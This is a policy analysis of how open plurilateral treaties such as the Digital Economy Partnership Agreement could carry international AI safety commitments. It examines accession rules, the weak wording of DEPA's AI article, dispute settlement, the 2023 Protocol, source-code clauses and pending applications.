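# Open-accession plurilateral agreements as a route to international AI safety commitments

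## What an open plurilateral agreement is, and what an AI safety commitment requires

An open plurilateral agreement is a treaty among a few states that is open for others to join. Trade ministries have turned to this form since the late 2010s, as agreement among all trading states has become harder to reach. The leading digital example is the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020. In *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*, Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry lists two later members, South Korea and Costa Rica, and eight applicants as of September 2026, including China.

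AI safety poses a similar problem. Researchers have proposed binding international rules to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm through misuse or loss of human control. The United States and China, home to most of the companies that train the most capable models (the frontier developers), have not agreed on any such rules. The question is whether a smaller group of states could write them and extend them as others join.

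### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A state takes on treaty obligations by consenting to them, under rules set out in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Usually negotiators settle a text and their governments sign it, but for most important treaties signing does not yet commit the state to the terms. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, signing shows a willingness to continue the process and obliges the state not to undermine the treaty's basic purpose in the meantime. The state becomes bound when its government formally consents by ratifying the treaty. Ratifying later gives the government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. For routine matters, governments often skip ratification and let the signature bind.

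A state that did not sign a treaty can still join it by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. It has no general right to do so, however. Under Article 15 of the Vienna Convention, a state can accede only if the treaty provides for it, if the negotiating states otherwise agreed to it, or if all the parties agree later.

A state becomes a party to a treaty only when it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. Unless the negotiators choose another rule, a treaty enters into force only when all of them have consented. Because that would let any one of them hold up the rest, they usually set a lower number, and sometimes they name countries that must be among those consenting. The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), required ratification by the United Kingdom, the Soviet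 Union, the United States and forty other signatories before it could enter into force. The *Text of the DEPA*, published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, allowed the agreement to enter into force ninety days after two signatories had finished their domestic procedures. States that want to begin without the major powers need a clause like DEPA's.

Parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, although a rule in it can become customary law over time and bind other states. Companies are not parties to treaties, so a treaty on AI affects a frontier developer only if a state with power over that developer has promised to regulate it.

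### Two states, some states, all states

A bilateral agreement has two parties, while a plurilateral agreement has more than two but does not need every state's consent. Trade law defines the term by World Trade Organization (WTO) membership. Under the strict definition in *Delivering Plurilateral Trade Agreements within the World Trade Organization*, a plurilateral agreement covers more than two WTO members but not all of them, and a multilateral agreement covers all of them.

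The WTO struggles to reach agreements among all 166 of its members, partly because of habit. Its founding agreement has rules for voting, but members do not use them (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). They decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. The National Board of Trade Sweden, in *Plurilateral Agreements and the future of WTO Trade Negotiations*, describes consensus among so many members as increasingly hard to reach and plurilateral agreements as a way for smaller groups to move ahead.

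New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade described a strategy of "concerted open plurilateralism" in its *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement National Interest Analysis* (2020). The ministry would agree rules with like-minded partners, let other states join later, and use the result to raise ambition in larger forums. It still preferred large forums because more states adopt the rules made there, but thought them less ambitious because more members have to consent.

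A plurilateral agreement binds only its members, but non-members can still benefit. Members of the Information Technology Agreement, a WTO deal on trade in technology products, extend its benefits to countries that never joined. Members of the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement keep the benefits to themselves. Hoekman and Sabel (2020) point out in *Plurilateral Cooperation in a Multilateral Trade Order* that sharing benefits with non-members is feasible only if the members together capture most of the gains, since otherwise too many outsiders free-ride. Benefits reserved for members, called club benefits, give a hesitant state a reason to join now instead of waiting.

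### What "open" can mean

Diplomats use "open" for at least three different rules, and the differences considerably affect how fast an agreement can grow.

The loosest accession rule lets any state join, as the NPT does. Any state that did not sign the treaty before it took effect may accede at any time, without the approval of existing parties. But the founders fixed the terms in advance. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so every other state must join as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

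A stricter rule lets outsiders apply but requires existing members to approve their entry. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) is a full trade agreement with tariff cuts. Article 5 of the text published by Global Affairs Canada, *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, opens it to any state or separate customs territory, on terms that the newcomer and the existing parties must agree. DEPA has a similar clause. Its members decide by consensus whether to open talks with an applicant and later whether to approve the terms, so each member can block an applicant at either stage. In trade circles, "open accession" normally means that outsiders may apply to join on published terms.

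The third rule is that anyone invited may join. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, opened its Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in 2024. Its members could sign, as could the European Union and eleven other states that had helped draft the text, including the United States and Japan. Everyone else needs an invitation from the organisation's Committee of Ministers, and the existing parties must consent to it unanimously (Council of Europe, 2025). In practice the candidate usually writes to ask for an invitation, so the procedure resembles an application. One difference is that the organisation also consults member states that have not joined the treaty.

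Hoekman and Sabel call a plurilateral agreement open if any country that can meet the membership conditions can take part. This definition does not specify who judges whether an applicant meets them. If each party judges and has a veto, the parties can keep out applicants who would ignore the standard, but any party can also block an applicant over an unrelated dispute.

### Modules and how they travel

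Many newer agreements are modular, meaning that each subject has a self-contained chapter that states can add, update or copy separately. Some older treaties are built in a similar way. The United Nations guide describes protocols that fill in the details of an earlier framework treaty, and optional protocols that only some of the treaty's parties ratify, which creates two tiers of obligation.

An agreement divided into modules does not necessarily let states choose which ones to join. Under Article 17 of the Vienna Convention, a state can consent to part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree. Hoekman and Sabel described DEPA as letting signatories opt in or out of modules, but New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade tells applicants to show how they will comply with all existing provisions, in *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)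 Accession Process*.

The Asian Trade Centre's *Unpacking the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*, written when the founders finished negotiating, sets out two ways a module can spread. A state can join the agreement, or governments can copy all or part of the text into another agreement or into domestic policy. A state that joins owes the duties to every other party and can hold them to the same duties. A state that copies a module into a different treaty owes the duties only to that treaty's parties, and one that copies it into its own law can repeal it without breaking a promise to anyone. Copying is quicker, and no existing member can veto it.

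### Five things a state could promise

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews AI treaty proposals published since 2023. Most set a threshold for which models to regulate, and many add requirements on the models and on developers' security and governance. The candidate obligations below cover that range, from the least demanding for a state to the most.

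1. Publishing safety frameworks: the state would pass a law obliging each frontier developer to publish its plan for finding and containing dangerous abilities in its models, and would give some authority the power to penalise those that do not.
2. Reporting serious incidents: the state would define in law what counts as a serious incident, set a deadline, and staff an office to receive the reports and share them with other parties.
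3. Giving official testers access to models: the state would need a technical body, such as the AI safety institutes that Britain, Japan and several others have founded, with a legal right to examine models.
4. Securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever copies them to run it: the state would set security standards for developers' computers and staff, and would inspect them against thieves as capable as a foreign intelligence service.
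5. Limiting training: the state would have to know who is running large training runs on its territory, license those above a set size, and stop the ones it refuses.

The first item on the list requires little of a government, partly because developers already do some of the work. Scholefield and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI report testing for some dangerous capabilities and refer to them in their risk policies. But an item's wording can matter more than its position on the list. A duty on each state to make developers report incidents within fifteen days would be a hard obligation, because it is specific and another state could establish a breach. A duty to recognise the importance of incident reporting would be a soft obligation, which a state could hardly break. Drafters could write any of the five items either way, and a soft clause on limiting training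 might be less constraining than a hard clause on publishing documents.

A state can easily prove that it gave testers access, but the tests are less conclusive than a treaty drafter would want. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result considerably, and Britain's institute wrote in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because it may answer biology questions and still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests that would persuade policymakers that a danger is real. Two other researchers, Miotti and Wasil, would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. If a treaty required testing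 without settling this dispute, parties could draw opposite conclusions from the same result.

Limits on training need a measurable proxy for danger. Most proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute tends to bring more capability, and it comes from physical hardware with a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can find and count the hardware. The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in its systemic risk category. Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start their limits lower, at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler argue for revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. By default, amending a treaty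 requires the consent of all its parties, which takes too long for such frequent revisions. The founders would probably have to let a committee or a technical body set the threshold.

### The major powers, and the way round them

Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons why researchers prefer international rules to purely national ones: checking compliance requires cooperation across the global chip supply chain, harm from AI crosses borders, and competing states may neglect safety. The last two are reasons to include the United States and China. If neither joins, members are still exposed to harm from models trained there, and a member that slows its own developers loses ground to rivals that do not slow down.

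The supply chain argument is more mixed. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Netherlands and factories in Taiwan, so governments outside the two powers control supplies that both powers need. A large market also gives some leverage, because a group of states can set conditions for selling a model to their citizens wherever its developer is based. It is much less clear how far that leverage would extend and what retaliation it would invite.

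Impatience is the other motive. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by a Berlin policy institute, cites a count of more than 1,300 AI policies worldwide, the vast majority of them non-binding. The study also suggests that a major power's participation does not guarantee a strong text. The European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations on the Framework Convention, and China was absent. The negotiators accepted exemptions for private-sector regulation and national security that, in GPPi's judgement, will probably weaken the result. States that start without the major powers avoid such bargains, but their rules may not bind the countries where they are most needed.

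### Spread, bind and reach

Three questions help in judging any such agreement: how many states have become parties, not just signed or applied (spread); whether the terms constrain those parties (bind); and whether the terms cover the actors who create the risk (reach). For AI safety, those actors are above all the frontier developers.

Firm wording alone does not make an agreement binding in practice. New Zealand's ministry found that the country could ratify DEPA without changing any law, so even DEPA's firmest clauses changed nothing there at first, though they may make later backsliding harder. Enforcement also matters. Many treaties provide for dispute settlement, a procedure by which one party can have another's compliance judged and sometimes penalised. In trade agreements, the usual penalty is to withdraw market access. Hoekman and Sabel doubt that such enforcement suits cooperation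 between regulators, who may refuse to take part if they fear open-ended liability. They prefer shared data, incident reports and regular review, but they make an exception where one country's policy harms others. AI safety seems to be such a case. Relaxing their own safety rules would be a poor way for the other parties to punish a state that allowed the release of a dangerous model, so the penalty would have to come from somewhere else, such as trade.

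The tests also conflict. Soft terms make an agreement easier to join, which helps it spread but makes it less binding. Strict terms can also be easy to accept if they don't affect the state that accepts them. A state with no frontier developer, for example, could accept a hard limit on training and change nothing at home. The number of parties therefore means little without knowing which of them host developers, supply their chips or buy their products.

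## What the texts of digital agreements oblige states to do

How far a treaty binds its parties depends largely on its verbs. In the *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* (DEPA), some articles begin "each Party shall adopt or maintain" and require the party to have a particular law. Others begin "the Parties recognise" or "the Parties shall endeavour", and a government can satisfy those while doing very little. The article on AI uses only the weaker verbs.

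### The sixteen modules

Modules 2 to 11 cover policy subjects, and the other six cover how the agreement works. The table gives each module's firmest requirement, including changes made by a 2023 amendment, the Protocol.

| Module | Subject | Firmest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scope and definitions | None; it leaves out most financial services, public procurement and government-held data |
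| 2 | Paperless trade, invoices, payments | Accept electronic trade documents, unless the law requires paper |
| 3 | Digital products | Charge no customs duties on electronic transmissions; since 2024, do not discriminate against other parties' digital products |
| 4 | Data | Have a law protecting personal data; since 2024, allow business data to cross borders |
| 5 | Cybersecurity and online safety | Try to cooperate |
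| 6 | Consumer trust | Have laws against online fraud and measures against spam |
| 7 | Digital identities | Try to make identity systems work together |
| 8 | Financial technology, AI, procurement, competition | Promote cooperation between financial technology firms |
| 9 | Innovation and open data | Try to collaborate on data sharing |
| 10 | Small businesses | Run a public website about DEPA and hold a regular dialogue |
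| 11 | Digital inclusion | Cooperate, in ways the parties choose |
| 12 | Joint Committee | Report on implementation at every meeting |
| 13 | Transparency | Publish relevant laws and answer other parties' questions about them |
| 14 | Dispute settlement | Enter consultations and accept arbitration |
| 15 | Exceptions | None; it lists what parties remain free to do |
| 16 | Final provisions | Give six months' notice before leaving |

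In Module 6, the founders chose to write a hard obligation. Every party must have laws against fraudulent or deceptive conduct that harms online shoppers, and the text gives examples, such as taking payment and never delivering the goods. If a party had no such law, another party could prove the breach from the statute book. The article on spam is more flexible. Each party must require senders to offer a way to opt out, require them to get consent in advance, or reduce spam by some other means. Drafters of an AI agreement could use the same form where states agree on a goal but differ over methods.

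Some of the other firm duties have loopholes. A party must treat electronic trade documents as equal to paper except where a domestic law requires otherwise, and it is free to pass such a law. Under a footnote to the data protection article, a party can meet its duty with laws that only enforce companies' voluntary promises.

Costa Rica's experience suggests that joining DEPA changes little in a country that already has modern digital laws. Before approving accession, a legislative committee consulted public bodies and summarised their replies in the Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Dictamen Afirmativo de Mayoría* (2025). The rural development institute replied that the treaty left its powers unchanged, and the utilities regulator that its powers were not significantly affected. The financial supervisor saw no conflict with its work, but this is weak evidence because DEPA excludes financial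 services apart from electronic payments. The council of Cartago was more cautious and thought that any duties for municipalities would need a special law. Few surprises were likely, because Costa Rica had already spent two years showing the existing members that its rules met DEPA's standards. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade had similarly concluded in 2020 that DEPA would change little in New Zealand law.

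### The AI article, verb by verb

Article 8.2, on artificial intelligence, has four paragraphs. In the first, the parties "recognise" that the use of AI has become increasingly widespread. This is a statement of fact, so a state cannot breach it.

In the next paragraph, the parties recognise the economic and social importance of ethical and governance frameworks that keep the use of AI "trusted, safe and responsible". They also "acknowledge" the benefits of understanding each other's frameworks and ultimately aligning them. A government with no framework still complies, because it has agreed only that frameworks are valuable.

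The first duty to act is in paragraph 3, which says the parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of" such frameworks. The word "shall" makes this legally binding, but parties only have to try to promote adoption. The article doesn't specify who should adopt a framework or what the framework must contain, so a voluntary guide for companies would qualify.

Under paragraph 4, parties that adopt frameworks "shall endeavour to take into consideration" internationally recognised principles, including explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values. A government could consider these principles, reject them all and still comply with the paragraph.

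Suppose that a DEPA party hosts a frontier developer but has no AI law, testing body or incident reporting system. The developer releases a model that its own tests suggest could help a novice build a biological weapon, and the government does nothing. If a ministry published voluntary guidelines on responsible AI some years earlier and an official still presents them at conferences, the state has endeavoured to promote a governance framework, so it has probably not breached Article 8.2. A party that has an AI safety law could even repeal it, because Article 8.2 does not require parties to maintain their frameworks. The consumer fraud article does require parties to maintain their laws, so a party could not repeal its consumer fraud law without replacing it.

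A state would probably breach a duty to endeavour only if it openly refused to try. The duty is still binding, so a tribunal could rule against a government that announced it would make no effort or that pressed companies to abandon their frameworks.

The article is also about the use of AI, and does not mention training models, securing their weights or testing them before release. Even a strict tribunal could not derive from it any of the five candidate obligations for AI safety, which range from publishing safety frameworks to limiting training.

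Some of DEPA's procedural duties are more binding, and they also cover AI. At each meeting of the Joint Committee, where the parties' officials run the agreement, every party must report its plans and progress in implementing it. Under Article 13.5, a party must also answer another party's questions about any actual or proposed measure that relates to the agreement. A government could therefore ask what another member was doing about AI and expect a reply, but it could not insist on a change of policy.

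*The DEPA at work* (Honey 2021), a paper for the Hinrich Foundation, a trade research organisation, describes many of DEPA's provisions as soft law and suggests that their flexibility may be an advantage. Costa Rica's financial supervisor likewise thought DEPA's principles might improve its own rules in the medium or long term, including those on adopting AI. The argument for soft provisions is reasonable where governments are still learning what works, as with digital identities, and where a country that lags behind harms mainly itself. It is much weaker for frontier AI, because a state that does not regulate its developers exposes other countries to the consequences.

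Drafters could make the article's obligation firm by using the consumer clause's verbs, so that each party "shall adopt or maintain" a law on, for example, incident reporting, but it would be difficult to find governments willing to sign such an agreement.

### How a dispute would run

Module 14 sets out how one party can challenge another, with a time limit at almost every stage.

1. Consultations. The complaining party makes a written request, and the other must reply within 7 days and begin talks within 30. The complaint can concern a measure that a government has only proposed. Other parties with a substantial interest may join in.
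2. Mediation, if both sides want it. Either can propose it at any time, and the other has 14 days to answer and may decline. The mediator tries to find a solution within 60 days but must not comment on whether the measure breaches DEPA.
3. A tribunal. If consultations have not resolved the matter 60 days after the request, the complaining party can ask for a tribunal of three. Each side appoints one arbitrator within 20 days, and the two sides try to agree on a chair. If the other side stalls, the head of the WTO can fill the empty seats on request, so a state cannot block a case by ignoring it.
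4. The report. The tribunal delivers an initial report within 150 days of the last appointment and a final one 30 days later. The parties must publish the final report within another 15 days.
5. Compliance. The losing party must remove the breach "whenever possible". If it cannot do so at once, it gets a reasonable period, which as a guideline should not exceed 15 months.
6. The penalty. If the breach continues, the two sides negotiate compensation. After 30 days without a deal, the winner can give notice that it will suspend "benefits of equivalent effect" (Article 14C.13), and it can begin 30 days later.

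At these speeds, a final report would take about nine months and a penalty more than two years. If the losing state challenged the size of the penalty, the tribunal would reconvene and have up to 90 more days to rule. A party can tolerate such delays in a dispute about customs paperwork, but if the complaint concerned the release of a dangerous model, the model would have been in use the whole time.

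There is no public record of any party bringing a dispute under DEPA. New Zealand is the treaty's depositary, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *DEPA text and resources* page lists texts and accession announcements but no disputes. This is good evidence that no tribunal has finished a case, because the parties would have had to publish the report. It is weaker evidence about earlier stages, because consultations and the content of mediation are confidential. Two governments could have settled a complaint without anyone knowing except the other parties, who receive copies of each request.

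### What the winner could withhold

In an ordinary trade agreement, the winner of a dispute can raise tariffs on the loser's exports. Those exporters then lose money and press their government to comply. DEPA contains no tariff cuts on goods, and a footnote to Article 14C.13 defines the benefits that a winner may suspend as concessions under DEPA itself, so the winner cannot respond by raising tariffs on goods.

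Most of what the winner of a dispute could withhold would do the loser little harm, or would hurt the winner too. A state that stopped accepting electronic customs documents from the loser's exporters would burden its own importers. The loser would barely notice if the winner stopped cooperating on small businesses. The most valuable promises the winner could suspend are the ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions and, since the 2023 Protocol, the free movement of business data. But DEPA's founders, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, made the same promises to one another in the CPTPP, a larger trade agreement. Suspending a promise under DEPA would not release a founder from the same promise in the CPTPP.

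DEPA lets a complaining party choose its forum when a dispute also arises under another trade agreement. A founding member of DEPA with a serious complaint about data would have good reason to choose the CPTPP, where it could threaten to suspend tariff preferences.

Suspending benefits is an especially poor penalty for breaching the AI article. The winning party should first seek to suspend benefits in the same subject as the breach, which here would mean no longer promoting AI frameworks itself. If that would be ineffective and the circumstances are serious enough, it can suspend benefits in another subject, but the penalty must still match the effect of the breach. It is hard to see how a tribunal would value another member's failure to endeavour to promote AI frameworks, and any figure would probably be close to zero. Members of an AI safety agreement that copied Module 14 would need to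 be able to withdraw something that a violator valued.

### The four articles left out, and the Protocol

Until 2024 any party could take the AI article to arbitration, but not four much firmer ones. These four articles:

- forbid a party to treat another party's digital products less favourably than similar products (3.3);
- forbid it to make companies hand over encryption keys or related design details as a condition of selling a commercial product (3.4);
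- require it to let information cross borders for business (4.3);
- forbid it to make companies use computing facilities on its territory as a condition of doing business there (4.4).

In the 2020 text, the founders only "affirm their level of commitments" on each subject and then quote rules they had already accepted in the CPTPP. Annex 14-A excluded the four articles from consultations, mediation and arbitration, and Annex I added that they created no rights or obligations between the parties under DEPA. A party could therefore bring a dispute over the AI article, which was almost impossible to breach, but not over the data rules, which a government could easily breach with one badly drafted law.

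The founders of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement signed its Protocol in July 2023, and the Protocol took effect on 20 March 2024. *Protocol to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's treaty record, gives the Protocol's purpose as "legal certainty and enforceability" for digital exporters and for countries applying to join. Costa Rica's accession bill, *Aprobación de la Adhesión de la República de Costa Rica* (2025), includes an official translation that shows what changed.

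The Protocol replaces all four articles with direct duties. Instead of affirming commitments made elsewhere, the parties now take on duties under DEPA itself, worded as "no Party shall" or "each Party shall". Both annexes cease to operate, and a footnote confirms that dispute settlement covers the four articles. The data articles now protect any "person of a Party", whereas the quoted rules used the CPTPP's term "covered person".

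The founders also exempted from all four articles any measure that a party considers necessary to protect indigenous rights and interests, provided that the party does not use it for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. For New Zealand, these measures include meeting its obligations to Māori under the Treaty of Waitangi. The article on digital products already excluded broadcasting, and the founders added a definition of the term. They also changed the article to let a party give different treatment under international agreements that were signed or in force before the Protocol took effect for that party.

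The data articles kept their main exception, which lets a party restrict transfers, or require local computing facilities, to achieve a legitimate public policy objective. The restriction must not be arbitrary, discriminatory or a disguised barrier to trade, and must go no further than the objective requires. A tribunal can now judge whether a government has met these conditions.

DEPA's history therefore supports the idea that a small group can start with weak terms and firm them up later. Its three original members did so less than four years after signing. But they were strengthening promises that they had already made to each other in another treaty, so the step demanded little of them. They also needed only three signatures, and a larger membership would have meant more governments that could refuse. They finished before South Korea became a party in May 2024, and Korea accepted the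 Protocol as part of the package, as Costa Rica did later.

The Protocol did not change Article 8.2, but it may affect AI safety through the data rules. A model's weights are information, and a company that sends them to a data centre abroad is transferring information for business. A party that banned such transfers to prevent theft would be restricting transfers that Article 4.3 now requires it to allow. It could probably justify the ban under the public policy or security exception, but before 2024 it would not have needed an exception under DEPA.

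### Security, secrecy and leaving

The security exception, Article 15.2, lets a party withhold information if it determines that disclosure would be contrary to its essential security interests, and take any measure "that it considers necessary" to protect those interests. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging because the state that relies on it also decides whether it applies. But under the public policy exception for data, a tribunal can ask whether a restriction was needed.

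Tribunals can sometimes review how a state uses a self-judging clause. In 2019 a WTO panel decided, in a case Ukraine brought against Russia, that it could examine Russia's use of a similar exception. That exception lists the circumstances in which it applies, including war and emergencies in international relations, so the panel could check whether one of them existed. DEPA's clause has no such list for measures that protect a party's own security, so a DEPA tribunal could probably review little more than whether the government acted in good faith.

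Article 16.6 adds an exception unrelated to security. No party has to give access to information if doing so would break its own law, harm the public interest, or "prejudice the legitimate commercial interests of particular enterprises".

These exceptions rarely matter for electronic invoices, but they could cover most of the subject of frontier AI, because governments treat the most capable models as a matter of national security and developers treat the details as trade secrets. Suppose an agreement required states to share reports of serious incidents and copied these two articles. If foreign hackers stole the model weights of a state's leading developer, the state could withhold the report on security grounds. If a model behaved dangerously in a company's own tests, the state could withhold the report by citing the company's commercial interests. Drafters would need to narrow the exceptions,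 for instance by listing a minimum set of facts that every party must share.

A party can also leave easily. Under Article 16.5 of DEPA, it can withdraw by written notice without giving reasons, and its exit takes effect after six months, sooner than the roughly nine months a complaint would take to reach a final report. Under general treaty law, a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before withdrawing, but the other parties have no DEPA benefits left to suspend once it has left.

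### AI in two other agreements

The members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed their Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026, after talks that began in September 2023. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, describes it as the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, with common rules on digital trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI. It will take effect 180 days after the signing, in May 2027, and replace a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce.

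ASEAN's treaty is legally binding as a whole, but individual articles may still require little. DEPA is legally binding too, and its AI article requires almost nothing. The signs so far suggest that ASEAN's members promised only to try to cooperate on AI, not to regulate it. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, suggested digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents as priority projects, none of which is about AI.

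The ASEAN agreement lets members that are ready go ahead with an initiative without waiting for the others, who can join later. This feature could be useful in an AI treaty. Gan's example was a group of countries opening data flows in certain sectors, with safeguards for privacy and national security. Such initiatives are in effect small open agreements inside a larger one. However, a state can belong to the larger agreement for years without taking part in its more demanding projects.

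Singapore's digital economy agreement with Australia, signed in August 2020, is a useful bilateral comparison because the two governments wrote it at almost the same time as DEPA. Its AI article begins with firmer wording than DEPA's, saying that the two governments "shall cooperate", in line with their own policies, by sharing research and industry practices, promoting responsible use, and encouraging commercial collaboration. Australia could in principle complain if Singapore shared nothing. On governance frameworks, however, the article uses DEPA's wording, and the two countries recognise the frameworks' importance and endeavour to promote them.

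Negotiating with only one partner thus produced a slightly firmer promise to exchange information, but no firmer promise to regulate. This is evidence from only one pair of countries, but it suggests that DEPA's AI article would have been soft even if fewer states had needed to agree on it. In 2020 neither government had a general AI law to offer the other, and trade negotiators rarely promise laws that their parliaments have not yet considered.

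### Source code and the testing of AI

Digital trade agreements can also limit what a government may demand from AI companies. The best-known example is a clause that forbids a state to require access to source code, the instructions that programmers write and computers run, as a condition of selling the software. Negotiators wrote these clauses because software companies fear that a government that sees their code will leak it or pass it to local competitors.

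The CPTPP's source code rule, Article 14.17, applies only to mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. A government can still require a company to modify its code to comply with the law. The USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020, goes further. It drops the mass-market limit and also protects algorithms expressed in the code, defining an algorithm as a sequence of steps to solve a problem or obtain a result. But it explicitly lets regulators and courts require a company to hand over code for a "specific" investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against leaks.

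Singapore has accepted similar clauses in bilateral agreements, including its treaty with Britain, in force since June 2022 (UK government, *Digital Economy Agreement*, 2023). The ASEAN agreement also covers source code protection, which Singapore's trade ministry lists among the emerging areas where the agreement breaks new ground (quoted in Abu Hassan, *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November*, 2026).

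DEPA has no article on access to source code. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's treaty register entry, *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*, lists the subject among the topics under discussion, but the founders left it out of the text they signed. The nearest equivalent is the ban on demanding encryption secrets, which covers only goods that use cryptography and only details related to that cryptography. DEPA therefore leaves its parties free to inspect the code of AI systems, although those that also belong to the CPTPP have promised not to require access to the source code of mass-market software.

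Consumer groups and some trade lawyers argue that source-code clauses will obstruct AI oversight. A rule that developers must submit a model for inspection before release is the kind of condition of sale that the clauses forbid. The USMCA's exception may not cover routine checks on every new model, because its word "specific" could mean that a regulator needs a particular case or suspicion before it can inspect one. The exception also covers only regulators and courts, so a government could not rely on it to give independent researchers access.

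Defenders of the clauses answer that words like "inspection" and "examination" are broad enough to cover ordinary regulation, and that agreements usually have general exceptions for measures needed to protect life and health. They also point out that governments can still demand documents, test results and explanations, none of which is source code. In October 2023 the United States, long the clauses' main sponsor, withdrew its support for them in the WTO's e-commerce talks, saying that Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies.

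Much of this disagreement depends on what a tester needs to see. Many tests for dangerous abilities require only a running model that the tester can question and give tasks, and a source-code clause does not obviously restrict that. A more thorough examination might need the model's weights. The natural reading is that weights are not source code, because training produces them and no programmer writes them. Companies could still argue that weights and code together express an algorithm, which the USMCA protects, and no tribunal appears to have ruled on the question. The clauses most restrict inspections of training code, for example to check that a developer has not hidden a training run above an agreed limit.

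An AI safety agreement could settle the matter among its own parties by stating that official testing is always allowed, but it could not change their obligations to other countries. Canada, for instance, made its USMCA promise to the United States, home of many of the leading developers. If Canada joined an agreement requiring code inspections and the United States did not, American companies could object and their government could bring a case under the USMCA. Canada would then have to defend the inspections under the exceptions for regulators or essential security. Its position would be much stronger if the AI agreement required only access to running models, or limited code inspections to named investigations.

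## Who has joined, who is waiting and why

DEPA requires little of a state that already has modern digital laws, yet it has gained only two members in the six and a half years since its founders signed it. South Korea joined in 2024 and Costa Rica in 2026. Eight other governments have applied, and two of them, China and Canada, have waited longer than either new member did. Part of the delay comes from the admission procedure, which can go only as fast as the most hesitant member allows.

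### The admission procedure

The procedure that New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade publishes has five stages.

1. Application. The government sounds out every member informally, then sends a formal request to New Zealand, which keeps the treaty's records.
2. Opening. The Joint Committee, on which every member sits, decides whether to start the process. It should do so within a "reasonable period", which has no fixed length, and must publish its decision.
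3. Working group. Officials from all the members examine the applicant's laws. The applicant shows how it meets the treaty's provisions and names any law it still has to change.
4. Decision. The working group recommends terms to the Joint Committee, which approves them and invites the applicant to join.
5. Ratification. The applicant has six months, which the members can extend, to finish its domestic procedures and formally accept the terms. The existing members complete their own procedures too. The applicant becomes a party 60 days after its acceptance or when the last member has finished, whichever is later.

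The working group also approves its report by consensus, so each member has another chance to block an applicant between the opening of talks and the final decision, and the procedure does not require it to give reasons. A member could also delay an invited applicant by not completing its own ratification, although the Joint Committee may then make a different arrangement.

A blocked applicant does not receive a refusal. If the committee cannot agree to open talks, the applicant may keep consulting the members, and the committee may return to the question later. The working group has no deadline either. Outsiders cannot tell whether one member is quietly blocking an applicant or the applicant is slow to change its laws.

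Applicants must show how they will comply with all of DEPA's existing provisions, which anyone can check against the published text. They must also commit to joint projects with some or all members that deliver "commercially-meaningful outcomes". Members settle these projects with each applicant case by case, so an applicant cannot know in advance how much is enough, and a hesitant member can ask for more.

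The founders seem to have adapted this procedure from the CPTPP's, because much of the wording matches the CPTPP Commission's *Decision by the Commission of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement* (2019). The biggest difference is in the second benchmark. A CPTPP applicant must open its markets for goods, services, investment and government contracts to the existing members, and submit its first offers within 30 days of the working group's first meeting. A DEPA applicant makes no such offers, so joining is easier, but the members also gain less by admitting anyone and have less reason to hurry.

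DEPA's members have relaxed the need for unanimity on joint projects. Under the DEPA Joint Committee's *Joint Committee Decision on Institutional Arrangements* (2025), any two or more members can run a joint project without the rest, but decisions about new members stay with the full committee.

### Ten applications

The table covers every known application. The list of applicants still waiting comes from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry and is as of September 2026. Their months of waiting are counted to early December 2026.

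| Applicant | Applied | Working group | Position | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Autumn 2021 | By August 2022 | Joined 3 May 2024 | About 31 |
| China | 1 November 2021 | August 2022 | In working group | 61 |
| Canada | May 2022 | August 2022 | In working group | 54 |
| Costa Rica | 23 December 2022 | October 2023 | Joined September 2026 | 45 |
| Peru | 23 May 2023 | November 2024 | Invited January 2026, completing procedures | 42 |
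| United Arab Emirates | Before mid-January 2026 | Before mid-January 2026 | In working group | More than 10 |
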